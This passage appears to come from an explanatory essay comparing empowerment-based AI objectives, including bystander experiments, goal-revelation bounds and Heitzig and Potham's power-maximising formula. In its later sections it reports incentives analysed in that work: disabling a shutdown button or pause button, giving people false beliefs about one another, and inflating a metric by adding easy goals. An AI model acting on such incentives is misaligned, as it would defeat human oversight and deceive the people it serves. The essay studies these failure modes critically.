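None of these assistants was rewarded for harming the bystander, but their rewards ignored the bystander's control. To include it, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. They tested it in 110 layouts where a person had to collect a key before reaching a goal. In 106 of these, an assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer.

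This remedy requires a weight for each person, and equal weights aren't obviously right when one person owns the assistant. The assistant also has to know what actions each bystander can take, which is unrealistic in a crowd. The simulated people never changed their behaviour in response to the assistant, so we can't infer from the experiment whether real bystanders would find ways around it.

### Control that nobody wants

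Even with only one person, more empowerment may not help that person get anything they want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* examines the connection between empowerment and a person's power to achieve goals, using a third quantity called goal revelation. This is the mutual information between a person's goal and the sequence of states that follows, or how much an observer could learn about the goal from those states. If a person has four equally likely possible goals, goal revelation can't exceed 2 bits.

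The paper proves that

floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

The argument has three steps:

1. Empowerment, in its closed-loop form, is the most information that the person's actions could carry into later states. The person's actual behaviour is just one way of choosing actions, so the directed information it produces can't be greater.
2. A goal affects the world only through the person's actions. Later states therefore can't reveal more about the goal than the actions convey.
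3. If people usually attain their goals, an observer can guess a person's goal from what came true. The guess is right at least as often as people succeed, and a standard result called Fano's inequality converts this success rate into a minimum amount of information.

For N equally likely goals, no two of which can both come true, the floor is

log₂ N − h(e) − e × log₂(N − 1)

Here e is the average failure rate and h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. The floor is zero if people do no better than chance. With four goals and a 90% success rate, it is 2 − 0.47 − 0.16 = 1.37 bits. A person who can attain their goals this reliably must have at least 1.37 bits of empowerment, but someone with plenty of empowerment may be unable to attain any of their goals.

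The seven useless switches described earlier, for example, offer more empowerment than an interface that lets the person attain any of four goals, so an assistant that maximises the person's empowerment would choose the switches. Goal revelation is zero with the switches, because trying to reach any of the goals does nothing, and 2 bits with the working interface. The assistant's mistake would be larger with 15 switches and 10 steps, because the switches would offer 40 bits of empowerment and the working interface only 5.36.

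An assistant that maximised goal revelation would avoid the switches, but it could make a different mistake. Suppose a drinks machine has one button for tea and one for coffee. It delivers the right drink 90% of the time and nothing otherwise. Someone then swaps the wires, but the customers don't know this and keep pressing the button for the drink they want.

| | Correct wiring | Swapped wiring |
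|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (bits) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Goal revelation (bits) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of getting the drink they want | 90% | 0% |
| Floor from attainment (bits) | 0.53 | 0 |

With either wiring, a drink reveals what the customer wanted and an empty tray reveals nothing, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. An observer who knew about the swap would infer from a cup of tea that the customer wanted coffee. A customer who knew about it could press the other button and get the right drink. Customers who don't know about the swap can't use this control to get what they want, and neither measure accounts for what people know.

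In 2022, Siddharth Reddy and colleagues noticed the same problem with interfaces that learn to interpret a user's commands. Shuffling the keys at random doesn't change the mutual information between commands and results. They added a term that favours intuitive interfaces, assuming that people give noisier commands when an interface confuses them. A measure of how often people attain their goals doesn't need this assumption.

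The measures also disagree in the paper's random environments, which had no useless switches or swapped wires. Empowerment and goal revelation had the same best state 57.8% of the time, while goal revelation and the floor did 41.8% of the time. The inequalities held in all 50,000 states, which is a useful check because, according to the paper, an AI model, Claude, carried out the derivations.

The paper also suggests a way to monitor how much power a system's users retain. An operator would record how often users attain the goal they are pursuing and how many of the possible goals each session satisfies. If users succeed 90% of the time and an average session satisfies one of four goals, the success rate expected by chance is 25%, and goal revelation is at least 1.37 bits. If users succeed just as often but an average session satisfies two of the four goals, the rate expected by chance rises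 to 50%, and the minimum falls to 0.53 bits.

The operator has to check that users do better than chance, because a system that reliably thwarts them also reveals their goals. Somebody also has to label each user's goal, which brings back some of the guesswork that empowerment was meant to avoid. The paper recommends against training a system on this number, because the system could learn to distort it.

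### Counting the goals people could attain

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) introduced an objective that measures attainment directly. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper revised the objective and derived most of its form from explicit conditions. Like POWER, it covers many possible goals, but it depends on how well people would actually do rather than on what the best possible policy would achieve.

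The 2026 version has four stages:

1. For each person and each possible goal g, estimate C(g), the probability that the person would attain the goal if they pursued it, with a discount for delay.
2. Combine the goals into that person's power, I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, where ζ is greater than 1.
3. Combine the people into a total, P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where ξ is positive.
4. Combine present and future totals into L = −log₂ of the average of [Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ)]^ρ, where γ discounts later times, η penalises uneven power over time and ρ penalises uncertainty.

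The machine favours actions that lead to a high L, but doesn't always take the best one. Heitzig and Potham designed it this way because the formula may leave out something important about power, and a machine that strictly maximised L could then do a lot of damage.

Someone who can attain any one of four goals with certainty has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. The exponent ζ gives more weight to reliability. If ζ is 2 and the person can attain each goal only half the time, the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1 and their power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If one of the four happens at random whatever they do, their power is −2 bits. Heitzig and Potham prefer ζ = 2 partly because of this symmetry between complete control and none.

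The other features follow from conditions that Heitzig and Potham think a measure of power should meet. Adding a goal that the person can't attain shouldn't change their power. If a delay makes every goal less attainable by the same factor, the ranking of situations shouldn't change, which leads to the exponent. Power over two unconnected situations should add up, which leads to the logarithm. But Heitzig and Potham chose the simple discounted probability in the first stage for convenience.

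The third stage is meant to protect people like the bystander. Suppose two people have 1 bit of power each and ξ is 1, so P is 0. If a machine raises one person to 10 bits and takes away the other's last choice, P falls slightly below 0, so the machine should leave them both with 1 bit. For an assistant that simply added up their power, the change would be an improvement from 2 bits to 10.

But the protection weakens as more people benefit. With three people at 1 bit each, P is −0.58. If the machine could raise two of them to 10 bits each by taking the third person's last choice, P would increase to almost 0, so the machine would do it. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to k other people, however large, can outweigh the loss of one person's last bit if ξ is at least log₂(k + 1). Protecting one person against a million others would require a ξ of about 20, whereas they used 1 in 2025.

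### How would such a machine behave?

Most of the evidence about this objective comes from analysing small examples. In one, the machine decides how many options to offer someone who makes mistakes. A machine that maximised the person's empowerment would offer as many as possible, whereas Heitzig and Potham's machine would stop at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how accurately the person chooses.

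They say this avoids overwhelming people, but the appealing choice of ζ = 2 may undervalue reliability. If β is 3, the person is about 20 times as likely to choose the option they want as any particular wrong one. With ζ = 2, the machine then offers 19 options, and the person gets what they want only 53% of the time. With five options, they would succeed 83% of the time, but the formula gives this shorter menu 1.8 bits of power, compared with 2.4 for the menu of 19. Raising ζ to 5 would reduce the menu to about five options.

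The results for confirming orders are more encouraging. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, is equally likely to make a mistake when asked to confirm it, and loses 1% of a goal's value with each step of delay. Their ability to attain the goal is 0.89 if the machine obeys at once, 0.96 if it asks for confirmation once, and slightly below 0.96 if it asks twice. The machine should therefore ask once. It should also make binding commitments about how it will respond to orders, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

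A machine that maximises people's power can still have a reason to avoid shutdown, because if it helps them a lot, switching it off reduces their power. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, it would usually disable a button that destroys it but leave a pause button working. In their numerical example, a person has 100 bits of power with the machine's help and 90 without it. The machine leaves the pause button working only if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in eleven. It might therefore disable the button for a person who has good reason to pause it often.

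In 2025, Heitzig and Potham also identified other unwanted incentives. The machine might gain more power than the people it helps, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs would make them coordinate badly. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the second behaviour. But they say it isn't clear that either effect is undesirable, since the machine would accept it only when it increased total human power. This defence is weak because it holds only if the formula captures everything that matters about power.

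The only learning experiment used a small grid in which a locked door separated a person from the goal. The machine wasn't told which cell was the goal and treated every open cell as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The objective can therefore produce useful help without a guess at the goal. But ordinary empowerment would also reward opening the door, because the person could then reach more cells. The experiment couldn't test the rule for sharing power either, because the grid had only one person.

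### What the machine must know about people

The machine has to predict how a person would behave with each possible goal, but it doesn't need to identify the person's actual goal. The 2025 version assumed that people act partly from habit and partly by choosing imperfectly between options, and that they may be wrong about what others will do. It also assumed that people expect the machine to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham included this last assumption to encourage the machine to make commitments, not because they thought it was realistic.

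A mistake in this model could lead the machine to rate its actions as helpful when they weren't. With the swapped drinks machine, for example, the swap would count as a problem only if the model represented customers as unaware of it. If the model assumed that they had worked it out, the two wirings would score equally well. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, and call for independent attempts to find such failures.

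The designer also has to choose the list of possible goals. As with POWER, the useless dial with 1,000 settings scores highly if each setting counts as a separate goal. Heitzig and Potham recognise that dividing some goals more finely than others would distort the measure. They consider counting every state of the world as a goal, which removes the designer's choice but lets the dial score highly again. A machine that could influence the list could also raise its score by adding goals that are easy to attain.
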